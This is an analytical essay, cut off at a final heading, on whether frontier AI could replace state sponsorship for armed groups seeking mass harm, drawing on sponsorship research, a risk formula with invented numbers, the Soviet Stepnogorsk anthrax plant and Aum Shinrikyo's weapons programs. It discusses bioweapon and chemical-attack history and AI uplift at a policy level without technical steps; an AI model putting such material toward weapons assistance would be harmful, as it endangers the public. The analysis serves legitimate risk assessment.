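# Do non-state actors need state sponsorship to misuse frontier AI for mass harm?

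## What states supply to armed groups, and how to test whether AI replaces it

Non-state actors are groups or individuals who use violence without being part of a government, such as insurgents, terrorist organizations, violent sects and people acting alone. Governments have often helped them. San-Akca (2019), in *Large-N Analysis in the Study of Conflict*, counted 454 armed groups that fought governments after 1945 and found that foreign states had backed 234 of them, about 52 percent, though the same article elsewhere puts the share at almost 60 percent. The help has included money, weapons, training camps and places to hide, and it mostly supported insurgencies and civil wars.

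Mass harm means an attack meant to kill or injure very large numbers of people. Much of the worry concerns chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The US National Academies wrote in 2024 that a terrorist nuclear attack would require a state's complicity, the failure of its controls or the failure of the state itself (quoted in Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026, *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*). Whether chemical or biological attacks depend on a state in this way is less settled.

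Frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI available at a given time, has reopened the question of whether armed groups need state sponsors, since a model can explain, plan and troubleshoot for people without government support. Gittipong Paruchabutr, a retired US Army colonel, argues in the Atlantic Council's *The state of terrorism, 25 years after 9/11* (2026) that AI agents will let small, poor groups in Southeast Asia project power on the level of a state. Kempkey and colleagues cite the researcher David Wells, who looked at the public cases of terrorists using generative AI in 2025 and found none in which it gave them something hard to get by other means. They may both be right, since Paruchabutr is predicting what AI will do, while Wells reviewed past cases more than a year ago.

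The argument is also hard to settle while "state support" can mean anything from a crate of rifles to a border that nobody patrols.

### Sponsorship, sanctuary and leakage

State sponsorship is a government's deliberate support for a non-state actor, such as arms, training, money or intelligence. For example, Ukraine reportedly sent drones and about 20 experienced operators to Hayat Tahrir al-Sham, the Syrian group that helped overthrow Bashar al-Assad in December 2024. Kempkey and colleagues note that the aid seems to have made only a modest difference, because the group had been making its own drones since 2019.

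Sanctuary is territory where a group can live and work without disruption, either because the government allows it or because the government is too weak to stop it. The Taliban allow it, and continued to host and shelter members of al-Qaeda, according to the US State Department's *Country Report on Terrorism 2023*. In Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger, jihadist groups move and recruit across land where the state has little or no authority. US law defines sanctuary more narrowly. Under the statute reproduced in the Congressional Research Service's *State Sponsors of Acts of International Terrorism* (2021), an area is a "sanctuary" only if the government consents to the use of its territory or knowingly tolerates or disregards it, so an area does not qualify merely because the government cannot police it.

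Leakage is the loss of a state's weapons, materials or expertise through theft or an insider, without a decision by its leaders. In Ukraine, men with links to Latin American drug cartels reportedly joined the International Legion, the unit for foreign volunteers, to learn drone warfare. The skill resembles what the Syrians received, but no Ukrainian leader decided to give it to the cartels.

In real cases, sponsorship can be hard to distinguish from leakage. Byman (2008), in *The Changing Nature of State Sponsorship of Terrorism*, describes a spectrum from states that control a group outright, through those that knowingly tolerate it or are unconcerned by it, to those that cannot act against it. He also warns that intelligence services sometimes back groups without approval from their country's leaders. At the time, some of the weapons held by the Colombian guerrilla group FARC came from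 Venezuelan military stocks. The weapons alone couldn't show whether the Venezuelan government had ordered the transfer, which would be sponsorship, or officers had sold them without authorization, which would be leakage.

The totals depend heavily on how researchers classify such cases. San-Akca's book *States in Disguise* covers 355 cases of states deliberately supporting rebels and 342 of rebels obtaining support by default, according to a review by Ncube (2017). Counting both roughly doubles the apparent amount of sponsorship. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program, a Swedish research group whose data on support to warring parties cover 1975 to 2017, counts only intentional support. Its *UCDP External Support Dataset (ESD) Codebook* (Meier, 2022) does not count porous borders or weak states as support, and it gives a separate code to parts of a state that act without authorization.

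The US list of state sponsors of terrorism is a worse guide. A government is listed for having "repeatedly provided support for acts of international terrorism", a phrase quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Syria's State Sponsor of Terrorism Designation* (2026), and can be removed after six months without such support and a promise not to provide it in the future. The United States removed Syria on August 24, 2026, VOA (2026) reported, leaving Iran, Cuba and North Korea, according to NOTUS's *U.S. Removes Syria From State Sponsor of Terrorism List*. Yet Byman judged in 2008 that Cuba and North Korea had provided almost no such support in recent years, while Pakistan, which had long aided groups fighting India in Kashmir, was not on the list.

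### What a sponsor gives, and what it holds back

Sponsors can offer explicit knowledge, meaning knowledge that can be written down, such as a protocol or a design. This is the kind of support AI could most directly replace. But written instructions were never very scarce, and Kempkey and colleagues point out that bomb-making manuals were available to anyone for decades without sophisticated attacks becoming much more common. They still think AI differs importantly from a manual because it answers follow-up questions. A human mentor can answer them too, but an informer might overhear any of those conversations.

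Hands-on training gives people tacit knowledge, which is hard-to-describe skill that comes from practice or from working beside others. War zones and state training camps are good places to gain it. Technology may allow some of this training to happen remotely. An older forecast by the US Office of the Director of National Intelligence described virtual training camps in which experienced plotters would instruct distant recruits from a safe location. How much skill can be taught this way needs to be tested, and the forecast offers no data on it.

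States also supply materials and finished weapons. A finished weapon is more useful than its parts because the recipient has much less to learn. A group given a working missile has to know how to use it, but not how to build it. A chatbot can't supply objects, so AI can only help a group make or obtain them itself, which takes longer and carries more risk of detection. Governments treat this kind of support as the gravest. The Uppsala rules count any sale of weapons of mass destruction to a warring party as support, even though they ignore ordinary commercial arms sales between states, and US arms-export law classes willing help with a group's chemical, biological or radiological weapons as support for terrorism.

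State money matters less than it used to, at least for small attacks, since many groups now fund themselves. Safe territory is harder to replace because it gives a group time to fail repeatedly and try again. Alex Plitsas, a former Pentagon official who writes on the Sahel in the Atlantic Council collection, says of Afghanistan before 2001 that the danger lay less in what al-Qaeda was on arrival than in what it "was able to become" there. States also provide logistical help, such as vehicles, transport, medical supplies and the building of camps. They share intelligence too, including satellite images and enemy positions. AI can help a group analyze images it already has, but it doesn't provide the satellite needed to take new ones.

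To protect their own interests, sponsors also withhold weapons or limit how groups use them. This sponsor restraint counteracts their other contributions, because a patron that makes a group more capable may also forbid an attack that would bring retaliation on the patron. In a review of Byman's earlier book on state sponsors, the Israeli terrorism researcher Ganor highlights its argument that many of the most capable groups carefully balance the benefits of state support against their own independence. AI offers help without requiring a group to give up independence to a state. The company that runs a model can impose some restraint by refusing requests or closing accounts, but nobody can do this with an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download and run without the developer's supervision.

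Byman's *Deadly Connections* observes that the global market in small arms had made a state's arsenal unnecessary for a group that merely wanted to use violence. Money, training and sanctuary remained vital. AI could likewise replace some of a state's contributions but not others, so it probably makes more sense to ask about each one separately than to ask whether AI can replace a sponsor.

### A formula for expected harm

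The contributions matter to the public only through the harm they make more or less likely. Kempkey and colleagues use a standard formula from risk assessment:

expected harm = attempt rate × success rate × severity

The attempt rate is how often non-state actors try a catastrophic attack, for example per year. The success rate is the probability that an attempt works, and severity is the amount of harm if it does. Multiplying the three gives an average, such as deaths per year, which can be the same for a string of small attacks and for one very unlikely disaster. Kempkey and colleagues see a realistic possibility that AI help with planning will raise the attempt and success rates in the near term. They think a rise in severity is unlikely, because people must still acquire materials, build things and avoid detection. They judge only the direction of these changes, not their size, and they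 assume that the groups have obtained capable AI.

An example with invented numbers shows how help from AI and help from a state sponsor could differ. Suppose an attempt succeeds only if the group has the right knowledge (probability 0.1), carries out the work properly (0.1), and gets its materials while staying secret (0.2). The chance of success is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.002, or one in 500. If AI raised knowledge to 0.5 and changed nothing else, the chance would be 0.01, or one in 100. If a sponsor raised all three to 0.5, it would be 0.125, or one in eight.

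| Invented case | Knowledge | Execution | Materials and secrecy | Success per attempt | Attempts | Expected successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.002 | 10 | 0.02 |
| AI raises knowledge | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 10 | 0.1 |
| AI raises knowledge and attempts | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 100 | 1 |
| Sponsor raises all three | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 10 | 1.25 |

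For the single group, AI is a poor substitute for a state sponsor. It makes success five times as likely, but the chance is still less than a tenth of what it would be with a sponsor. Even perfect knowledge would raise the chance only to 0.02, because the chances of completing the other two steps would not change.

The risk to everyone else also depends on how many people make attempts. If AI also draws in more people, so that attempts go from 10 to 100, expected successes rise from 0.02 to 1, close to the sponsored group's 1.25. That comparison understates AI's relative danger because it assumes the sponsor approves every attempt. If the sponsor forbids nine in ten, the sponsored group's expected successes drop to 0.125. The unsponsored people using AI would then be expected to succeed eight times as often in total, though each is far less capable than the sponsored group.

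The example's main omission is that the steps are not independent. Multiplying 0.1 by 0.1 assumes that a group with the right knowledge is no better at carrying out the work than a group without it. This is rarely true, because people who learned the theory in a laboratory usually learned the practical skills there too. Suppose that 10 out of 100 groups have the knowledge, and 5 of those 10 also have the skill. With the same 0.2 for materials and secrecy, the average chance of success is 0.01. If AI then brings the knowledge to 40 more groups, but only 2 of them have the skill, the average rises to 0.014. This is a gain of 40 percent, compared with 400 percent in the simple version.

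Dependence can also raise the table's figure. A model that coaches people through their mistakes may improve execution as well as knowledge. If execution rises to 0.3, the figure goes from 0.01 to 0.03. The arithmetic doesn't show which effect is larger.

The extra 90 attempts raise a similar problem, because they would come mostly from people who had not thought an attack feasible before and who are probably less able than the original ten. More attempts also mean more suspicious purchases and more chances for the police to learn what to look for. The example also holds severity fixed, although a sponsor's weapon might do far more damage than a homemade one. Kempkey and colleagues' own model has the same problem because it treats each route to harm separately. It understates the total where routes reinforce each other and double-counts where they share a cause, such as the spread of AI.

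### What would count as replacement

Uplift is how much better people do at a task with AI than with the resources they would otherwise have. A correct answer from a chatbot provides little uplift if the person could have found it in an hour at a library. Experts convened by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) say uplift is hard to measure in biology because the data are variable and laboratory work depends partly on tacit knowledge.

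How much AI adds also depends on the attacker. A threat model is an explicit account of who might attack, with what resources, by what general route and to what effect. A trained scientist's knowledge may already be at 0.5, so AI that supplies more of it adds little. A beginner may gain much more knowledge but still have almost no chance of completing the remaining steps.

Large uplift also does not amount to replacing a sponsor. A trial that compares people using AI with people using the internet measures the difference between the first two rows of the table, and the sponsor is in the fourth. To show that AI replaces a sponsor's instructors, a trial would have to find that people with AI do hands-on work about as well as people trained in person by an expert. Good written answers would show only that AI replaces the sponsor's documents.

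Outside the laboratory, the strongest evidence that AI can replace state support would be an unsponsored group using AI to do what comparable groups had managed only with a state's help. Seized devices or court records would need to show that AI got the group past the step where others had stopped. If capable groups value independence as much as Byman thinks, those that can replace a sponsor should start turning sponsors down, which would also be evidence.

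It would be evidence against replacement if groups with AI kept failing to get materials, do the hands-on work or maintain secrecy. So would finding that AI improved people's scores on written tests but not their work in the laboratory, or that armed groups using AI every day still accepted a patron's conditions in return for weapons and the use of its territory. If the groups that gained most from AI were those with state backing, that would also count against replacement, because AI would then be adding to sponsorship.

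Some commonly cited facts are weak evidence about whether AI can replace state support. A group's use of a chatbot to write propaganda doesn't show whether AI can help it with weapons. Nor does a lack of interest in CBRN weapons show much, since the group may have no use for them. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence expected most terrorist attacks to keep using small arms and improvised explosives because these are generally sufficient and reliable.

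The absence of a catastrophe is also weaker evidence than it seems. In the third row of the table, where expected successes have risen fiftyfold, the chance that all 100 attempts fail is still about 37 percent, so a decade could pass without a catastrophe even if AI had made the world much more dangerous. Failed and abandoned attempts are more informative, because they show where a group got stuck and whether a state or a model could have helped it get further.

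## The Soviet anthrax program and the difficulty of passing on skill

In the 1980s, scientists at Stepnogorsk, a Soviet plant in Kazakhstan, tried to produce an anthrax weapon that a Russian institute had already designed. They had nearly everything a state sponsor could offer an armed group, including money, equipment, samples, full written protocols and a closed site safe from police. They still needed five years, according to Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2026), in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*. She studies biodefense at George Mason University and has interviewed veterans of the Soviet and American weapons programs. She uses the case to argue that AI will help would-be attackers much less than many people fear.

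### Five years with full instructions

The Soviet Union invested heavily in the plant. Construction began in 1982 beside a civilian biotechnology factory that supplied heat, electricity and some of the specialists, according to *Former Soviet Biological Weapons Facilities in Kazakhstan* (Bozheyeva, Kunakbayev and Yeleukenov, 1999). The plant recruited leading biotechnologists and talented young scientists from Russia, where research institutes ran special courses for them. The staff grew from 350 people in 1984 to about 800 in 1991. The director had already run another facility in the same program.

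Even with the protocols and samples, the staff at Stepnogorsk still lacked some of the knowledge they needed until a team from the institute that had designed the weapon came to work beside them. Adapting the protocol to the plant's own equipment, people and surroundings took three more years of experiments, and the resulting weapon differed from the Russian original. NTI's *Joint Stock Company "Biomedpreparat-Engineering Center"*, a history of the plant by a nonproliferation organization, roughly fits this account. It says core specialists and equipment moved to the plant between 1984 and 1987, and that the plant had developed its anthrax agent by 1988.

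Stepnogorsk clearly needed instructors as well as written instructions, and most of the work of adapting the protocol came after the instructors had filled the gaps in the documents. An armed group might still be years away from a weapon of this kind even if a sponsor sent it both manuals and teachers.

Good teachers seem to save time. In the Hear This Idea podcast episode *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, she described another Soviet center, where leading virologists took about five years to learn weapons work with help from specialists at an older facility. American scientists, whose program began with no one experienced in such work, told her they had needed about two decades. These are recollections, and the two programs differed in many other ways, so the gap is only a rough guide to how much time experienced teachers save.

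### Personal, communal and organizational knowledge

The documents left out tacit knowledge. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thinks analysts often define it too narrowly, as laboratory tips that nobody has bothered to write down. Some tacit knowledge is like that, and scientists working together can put it into words. The rest is harder to pass on, and she classifies it by who or what holds it.

Personal knowledge belongs to one person, who builds it through years of practice and may not even know they have it. She told Hear This Idea a story from physics about Soviet scientists who reported measurements of sapphire so good that Western colleagues suspected them of making up the numbers. After the Soviet Union collapsed, one of them visited a British laboratory and demonstrated the method. The sapphire hung from a thread that the Soviets had greased with oil from their own skin, while the British used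 animal fat. The British then needed about a year of practice to match the results. The visit also showed them that the result was possible, which gave them a reason to keep trying.

Someone who has mastered a skill in one laboratory may be unable to use it in another. A Belgian researcher spent about a year at a New York laboratory learning one manual step in an experiment and eventually mastered it, but could not reproduce the work back in Belgium.

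Communal knowledge builds up in a team, and no single member has all of it, so one scientist who defects to an armed group brings much less than the team's combined knowledge. After the Soviet collapse, the United States funded former weapons scientists to stay at their old institutes so that they wouldn't go to Iran or North Korea. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley says her instinct was also to support this policy. She later concluded that, at institutes whose skill was mostly communal, it preserved weapons expertise by keeping teams together.

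Organizational knowledge lies in an institution's habits and structure, such as how one division hands its work to the next and whether staff can safely admit a mistake. An institution can lose this knowledge without meaning to. The historian Alex Spelling gives an American example in Eden, Egert and colleagues' *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3* (2016), a set of reviews of Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's book *Barriers to Bioweapons*. Even with far more money than any armed group, the US government struggled in the early 2000s to reproduce a material it had previously made for its Trident missile warheads, because many of the specialists had retired.

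Bad working habits can damage a weapons program as much as lost skills. *Notes on Barriers to Bioweapons*, a reader's collection of extracts from the book, includes the finding that harsh punishment for failure led staff in the Soviet and Iraqi programs to report fake results. According to the same extracts, the Soviet program cost an estimated $35 billion over sixty years, and its results were disappointing for the money.

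### Why AI might not help much

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley applies this to AI in three steps. She first claims that a model supplies only explicit knowledge. Its instructions may be clearer than a scientific paper, and it may answer questions about them, but they are still instructions, which the Stepnogorsk staff had plenty of.

She also argues that beginners can't tell when the model is wrong. She cites recent experiments in which AI-generated protocols and troubleshooting advice contained critical errors that a non-expert would miss. Experts are more likely to catch these errors, though they too would have to check the advice in the laboratory. AI may therefore be most useful to experts, even though beginners need more help.

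Her last point is that a biological agent is not yet a weapon. A program has to get through several stages that each require their own skills, and someone has to make the stages fit together, because problems at one can ruin the work of another. Secrecy makes this harder, because a covert program keeps its people apart when they most need to talk to each other. Most public assessments look at whether AI could help with the first stage, design, and so miss most of the difficulty.

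This argument predates chatbots. Her frequent collaborator Kathleen Vogel studied the same plant and concluded, in *Analyzing Knowledge Production in Soviet Bioweapons Development*, that money, recipes, equipment and infrastructure are not enough to produce a weapon. In *Barriers to bioweapons*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2012) extended the idea to smaller state and terrorist programs, and found that secrecy further restricted the spread of knowledge. Revill and Jefferson (2014), in *Tacit Knowledge and the Biological Weapons Regime*, also thought that security debates neglected tacit knowledge, but found that information and communications technology had already eroded parts of it. So even some researchers who took the barrier seriously were unsure how long it would last.

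The three steps are not equally certain. The first is almost true by definition, since anything a chatbot writes is written down. But it doesn't establish how much less practice a person would need at a laboratory bench if a patient adviser were always available.

The claim about errors could weaken quickly because it depends on how often models make them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, found that models matched or beat experts on many tests of knowledge relevant to biological weapons. It also found substantial uncertainty about how this affects the actual risk. Some developers added stronger safeguards because they could not rule out that their models would meaningfully help beginners.

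Joining the stages looks like the most lasting obstacle, since a better answer to one question doesn't organize a team or supply what it lacks. Automation could still reduce this obstacle. Olvera, in *Tacit Knowledge*, describes biology as a trade that people learn by apprenticeship, closer to plumbing or surgery than to other sciences. Yet even the most skeptical biosecurity experts she interviewed expected that general-purpose laboratory robots, guided by AI, could eventually make expertise much easier to transfer. For now, automated laboratories are mostly built for particular projects, and experts must set them up for each new one. George Mason University (2024) summarizes Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's general answer to such predictions, which is that new tools create new problems that take new expertise to solve.

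### The case that the barrier is lower

In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, published by the research organization RAND, Brent and McKelvey (2025) think people have felt falsely secure because they rely on tacit knowledge as a barrier to weapons development. The paper starts with a Norwegian ultranationalist who, without real training or a teacher, learned enough chemistry to build a bomb. They consider what he did more complex than much routine laboratory work with viruses. If he could learn it alone, they argue, hands-on apprenticeship cannot be as necessary as skeptics say.

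The paper then turns to biology, where researchers have already documented many of the steps in working with viruses. It uses the two cases to list what makes a practical technical project succeed, and argues that a language model can put these things into words. In conversations about a test task in virology, three models from 2024 gave guidance that the paper judged accurate. The paper concludes that models could already guide a motivated person toward a biological weapon. The three models it tested are now two years old and far behind the current ones.

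Scientists at SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, make a different argument. Jia, Bostock, Mak and colleagues (October 2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, who have about 60 years of laboratory experience between them, accept that expert judgment takes years to acquire. Their complaint is that people put it in the same category as basic laboratory skill, which makes the whole barrier look higher than it is. They estimate how long each kind of skill takes to learn:

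| Skill | Estimated time to learn |
|---|---|
| Basic manual techniques | Days with supervision, weeks without |
| Carrying out a protocol in order and on time | Weeks to months |
| Recognizing common failures | Weeks to months |
| Adapting a protocol to local conditions, equipment or scale | Months to years |
| Diagnosing failures that no document covers | Years |

According to Jia and colleagues, the simplest route to biological harm needs only the basic skills. If so, inexperience offers little protection, because an attacker can overcome it in weeks or months. They note that American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, and that about 7,500 students a year take part in iGEM, an international competition in engineering biology. Some teenagers have done successful experiments at home.

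Most of those people learned from teachers in working laboratories, so the numbers are better evidence that basic skill is common than that people can learn it alone. Common skill is still a problem, because an armed group that can recruit someone with a degree doesn't have to turn a complete beginner into a biologist. Such a person would also be better than a beginner at spotting a model's mistakes, and might still know little enough to gain a lot from its advice. A debate about beginners could therefore leave out the people AI would help most.

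The SecureBio estimates also agree with the history of Stepnogorsk better than the essay's title suggests. The plant spent three years adapting a protocol to a new site, and the table's estimate for that task is months to years. Both sides think this kind of skill is slow to acquire, but they disagree about whether an attacker needs it. SecureBio says the simplest route does not require it, but proving this publicly would mean describing the route, so outsiders have to take much of the claim on trust.

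### What a state program shows about a small group

People disagree partly because they define "biological weapon" differently. In her reply to the reviewers in Eden and colleagues, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley says she means a weapon that can cause mass casualties, "not simply highly localized contamination". She therefore excludes the Rajneeshees, a religious sect in Oregon that spread salmonella in 1984. They carried out their attack without state support, but on a much smaller scale than the Soviet program was designed for.

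Jacques Hymans, a political scientist who reviewed the book, thinks her own cases suggest that a weapon for mass killing might be easier to make than one for the battlefield. Armies want weapons that hit a chosen target, work predictably and spare their own soldiers, but someone who merely wants to kill many people can do without these things. He cites the accidental release of anthrax in 1979 from the Soviet military institute at Sverdlovsk. It killed about 70 people, and Hymans writes that it might have killed tens of thousands if the wind had been blowing toward the town. The Soviets then spent years more working on a weapon that the military would accept.

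She replies that Sverdlovsk was an accident with an unfinished product, and that an agent becomes a weapon only after processing and testing. This defends her definition but doesn't really answer Hymans, because the unfinished product still killed dozens of people. However, it came from a state institute, in a military program that went back to the 1920s. The accident shows that a program can fall short of military standards and still be very dangerous, but not that a small group could get that far.

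The five years at Stepnogorsk are also an imperfect measure of how hard it is to pass on skill. The plant was new, its staff was growing, and specialists were arriving as late as 1987. The dates are uncertain too. She told her reviewers that the plant completed the production process in the early 1980s, which is hard to reconcile with construction beginning in 1982. The Soviet program was also badly run. Alexander Montgomery, another reviewer, lists its problems and wonders how it "ever produced anything useful at all". He was writing about genetic engineering, but the same doubt applies to the anthrax work. Bad management probably caused some of the delay, and a better-run group with the same documents might have gone faster.

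Small groups would avoid some of these difficulties, because they don't have to transfer a process between distant sites or overcome rivalry between ministries. But they have to supply every skill themselves, with no other institute to turn to for help. When Ben Ouagrham-Gormley asked a former Soviet weapons scientist whether terrorists could make an anthrax weapon, the scientist first said it would be easy. She then asked the scientist to go through the process step by step, and at each step the scientist thought of something else terrorists would need to know. By the end it no longer seemed so simple, and she told Hear This Idea that American veterans changed their minds in the same way. However, the veterans were imagining the kind of weapon they had made themselves, and a small group might settle for something much cruder.

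Her evidence on non-state groups is thin. Of the five programs the book compares, only one belonged to a non-state actor, the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo, and she concedes that the sect operated more like a state than most terrorist groups do. Philip Egert, a reviewer who otherwise admires the book, says that her framework suits states better because terrorist groups may prefer a cheap conventional attack to years of work on a weapon that might fail. That preference would lower the attempt rate, but it is little guide to how many of the remaining attempts would succeed.

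Stepnogorsk is therefore good evidence that written instructions cannot replace a sponsor's experts when the aim is to reproduce a sophisticated weapon. It is much weaker evidence about the minimum skill a group would need to cause mass casualties in a cruder way.

### From explosives to biology

The Norwegian case refutes an extreme version of the tacit-knowledge argument, in which nobody can learn dangerous practical work without a teacher, because one determined person did. But he is a single success, picked out because he succeeded, and nobody knows how many others tried something similar and gave up. His case shows only that the success rate for self-taught attackers is above zero, not whether it is one in five or one in five thousand, and the expected harm depends heavily on that difference.

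Skill in chemistry also doesn't carry over neatly to biology. The materials in a biological program are alive, and they change over time and react to their handling and surroundings in ways that may be hard to notice. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thinks this is why skill matters so much more in biology than access to materials. She also told Hear This Idea that experience with one organism often doesn't help much with another. If so, there is even less reason to expect someone who succeeds with a bomb to succeed with a pathogen. Patience, persistence after setbacks, and the ability to follow a long procedure may carry over. These matter in any technical project, and a chatbot cannot simply give them to someone.

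The stronger half of Brent and McKelvey's case is about the documentation of laboratory methods, because it concerns biology directly. Scientists can now read much of what an earlier generation learned at the bench. But the Stepnogorsk staff had detailed documents written by the people who designed their weapon, and they still needed those people to come. Brent and McKelvey could not show whether a model would do better than those documents, because they tested the accuracy of its guidance in conversation and did not have a beginner follow it in a laboratory.

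## Aum Shinrikyo, a rich group with scientists and no sponsor

Aum Shinrikyo was a Japanese sect that tried and failed to make biological weapons in the early 1990s. It is the only non-state group in Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's comparison. Its members also made sarin, a nerve agent, and killed people with it in 1994 and 1995. Nobody has shown that a government sponsored the sect, so it is a rare example of what a determined group with money and trained scientists can do without a state.

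Most of the evidence comes from two investigations. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Global Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1995) is a staff statement from seven months after the Tokyo attack, when most of the Japanese trials were unfinished and the staff could not confirm many press reports. Yuki, Hough and colleagues (2011) had more time and better access for *Aum Shinrikyo*. They interviewed and wrote to former leaders of the sect for a Center for a New American Security (CNAS) project led by Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary. CNAS is a Washington research organization. Some of those leaders were on death row and were recalling events from more than fifteen years earlier.

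### What the sect had

Shoko Asahara, a former yoga teacher, built Aum Shinrikyo in the 1980s around his prediction of a coming apocalypse. Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* puts its membership in Japan at about 10,000 by 1995. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations heard estimates of 40,000 to 60,000 members worldwide, most of them in Russia. Japanese officials put the sect's assets at more than 100 billion yen, or about $1 billion. Followers handed over their savings and homes. The sect also ran computer shops and noodle restaurants, sold bottles of Asahara's bathwater for $20, and reportedly took $9.2 million from one town in return for leaving.

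Asahara organized the sect like a government, with ministries. The science ministry reportedly had more than 300 members, including skilled scientists. Its chief chemist had a master's degree in organic chemistry and is said to have joined because the sect's laboratories were better than his university's. The sect owned 16 properties in Japan and a 500,000-acre sheep farm in Australia, and it had informants in the police and the armed forces.

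Aum also had legal protection. In August 1989 the Tokyo government recognized it as a religious corporation under a postwar law written in reaction to the imperial government's abuses against religious groups. Police could still investigate religious corporations for crimes, but Japanese officials told the U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations that this was difficult or impossible in practice. In November 1989, members murdered Tsutsumi Sakamoto, a lawyer for the sect's critics, along with his wife and baby son. Subcommittee staff heard that the lack of any official response emboldened the sect.

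Aum therefore had something close to sanctuary in a rich country with a capable police force. Japan did not mean to help the sect, but its caution about religion gave Asahara the safe place to work that other groups have needed a friendly or failing state to provide. But he lacked the rest of a sponsor's help. No government is known to have given him a finished weapon or sent veterans of a weapons program to teach his scientists. He also had no patron who might have told him to stop.

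### Biological failures and chemical attacks

In February 1990 Asahara and 24 followers ran for parliament, and all lost badly. Bleek thinks this humiliation turned the sect from preparing to survive the apocalypse to trying to start it. Asahara ordered his followers to obtain a biological agent, and that year they released what they had made near two US naval bases, Narita airport, the parliament and the Imperial Palace. Nobody seems to have fallen ill, and the authorities noticed nothing.

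That fall, police arrested three of the sect's leaders over a fraudulent land purchase, not knowing that the sect was building a chemical weapons plant on the land. Expecting a raid, the sect dismantled both its chemical and its biological facilities. It resumed its biological weapons work in 1992 with a different agent, which it released in Tokyo in 1993. Neighbors complained about the smell, and police visited and took samples, but nobody tested them until after the subway attack two years later. Another attempt with the first agent in 1993 also failed. Bleek found no evidence that any of these releases harmed anyone.

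Asahara told his leaders in 1993 to develop the chemical weapon sarin, according to *Tokyo Subway Sarin Gas Attacks*, from Japan's Ministry of Justice. On June 27, 1994, the sect released it in a residential part of Matsumoto, a city in central Japan. On March 20, 1995, five members released it on five Tokyo subway trains during the morning rush hour. Police raided the sect's headquarters two days later and eventually arrested about 400 members.

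Death counts for the Tokyo subway attack range from 12 to 14. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Aum Shinrikyo* gives 12, a figure from a 2010 US government report. *25 Years After the Tokyo Subway Sarin Gas Attacks*, from the Public Security Intelligence Agency, the Japanese body that monitors the sect's successors, gives 13. According to The Japan Times (2020), 13 victims had died by the end of 1996, and a fourteenth died in March 2020 after 25 years of severe brain damage. Fourteen is therefore the best current figure, and Jiji Press' *Tokyo Sarin Attack Victims Remembered on 31st Anniversary* (2026) uses it.

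Casualty counts vary by source. The Japanese agency's figure of more than 5,800 injured in Tokyo covers people who received payments under a law for Aum's victims, and other reports give more than 6,000. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* (2026) counts only 50 people as severely injured. For Matsumoto, the agency gives 8 dead and 140 injured, based on trial records, while the US State Department's *Country Report on Terrorism 2021* gives 7 dead and about 500 injured. Adding the later Tokyo death to the Japanese figures brings the total killed in the two attacks to 22.

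### How the sect got in its own way

According to the CNAS researchers' summary of their findings, reprinted in Wittes (2011), *New CNAS Report on Aum Shinrikyo*, the sect's leaders did most of the key work themselves. This made the programs easier to hide, but it also cut the leaders off from the skills of their followers, who included many science graduates. Bleek says that roughly a dozen people in the inner circle carried out the attacks, while ordinary members helped in the weapons plants, probably often without knowing what they were making.

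The leaders were not always the right people for the job. According to CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), Danzig pointed out that the head of the biological program had trained in a different branch of biology from the one he needed. Leaders with pet projects also exaggerated their progress to please Asahara. As in the Soviet and Iraqi programs, the person who controlled the money did not have a clear idea of what was working.

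The sect also paid little attention to its own tests. In 1990 its product had no effect on laboratory animals, and a member who fell into a tank of it nearly drowned but showed no sign of poisoning. The sect released it anyway. In 1993 it began large-scale production of the second agent without evidence that it had anything dangerous. A competent manager would have stopped both projects, but Asahara had the authority to continue them. Few people around him would object, and by then the sect had killed one member who wanted to leave.

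The CNAS researchers call the police pursuit of Aum "remarkably lax", but they found that even occasional police action, or the fear of it, badly disrupted the group's weapons work. Its leaders shelved their programs several times. The clearest example is the arrests in 1990, which shut down the weapons facilities even though the police were only investigating a land deal.

But the police mostly left the sect alone, which gave it time to recover from its mistakes. The subway attack came more than five years after the Sakamoto murders and almost nine months after the Matsumoto attack. The journalist David Ignatius, whose column Wittes quotes, wrote that the police had evidence that the sect was making chemical weapons but could not prosecute, because no Japanese law specifically banned the manufacture of poison gas. Yuji Nakamura, a lawyer for the victims, says in ABC News' *30 years after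 deadly Tokyo subway gassing* that the attack "could have been prevented", and he blames a botched investigation of the sect's earlier crimes.

From January 1995 the Japanese press reported on the sect's possible crimes, and sect members in the armed forces warned the leaders that the police were planning a raid. Asahara ordered the subway attack to prevent the raid. The attack was prepared in haste, which may well have kept the death toll down. But police pressure also seems to have prompted the attack, at least on that date, so a late raid that the sect knew about in advance may have made an attack more likely but less severe.

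The biological and chemical programs had the same leader, secrecy and police to worry about, so organization can't fully explain their different results. Danzig thinks the difference lies in the work. At the study's launch, he said that biology takes a "hands-on feel" for growing living things, whereas someone with the right training in chemistry can follow a recipe. RAND (2024) also attributes the biological failure to a lack of scientific understanding. This fits the argument that tacit knowledge matters more in biology. But the sect's chief chemist was working in his own field and its chief biologist was not, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the science from that of the choice of scientist.

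Bleek thinks the sect's biological program had so many problems that it would have failed to cause mass casualties even if the sect had solved the most obvious one. A group in that position would gain little from help with any single problem.

### Was Russia a sponsor?

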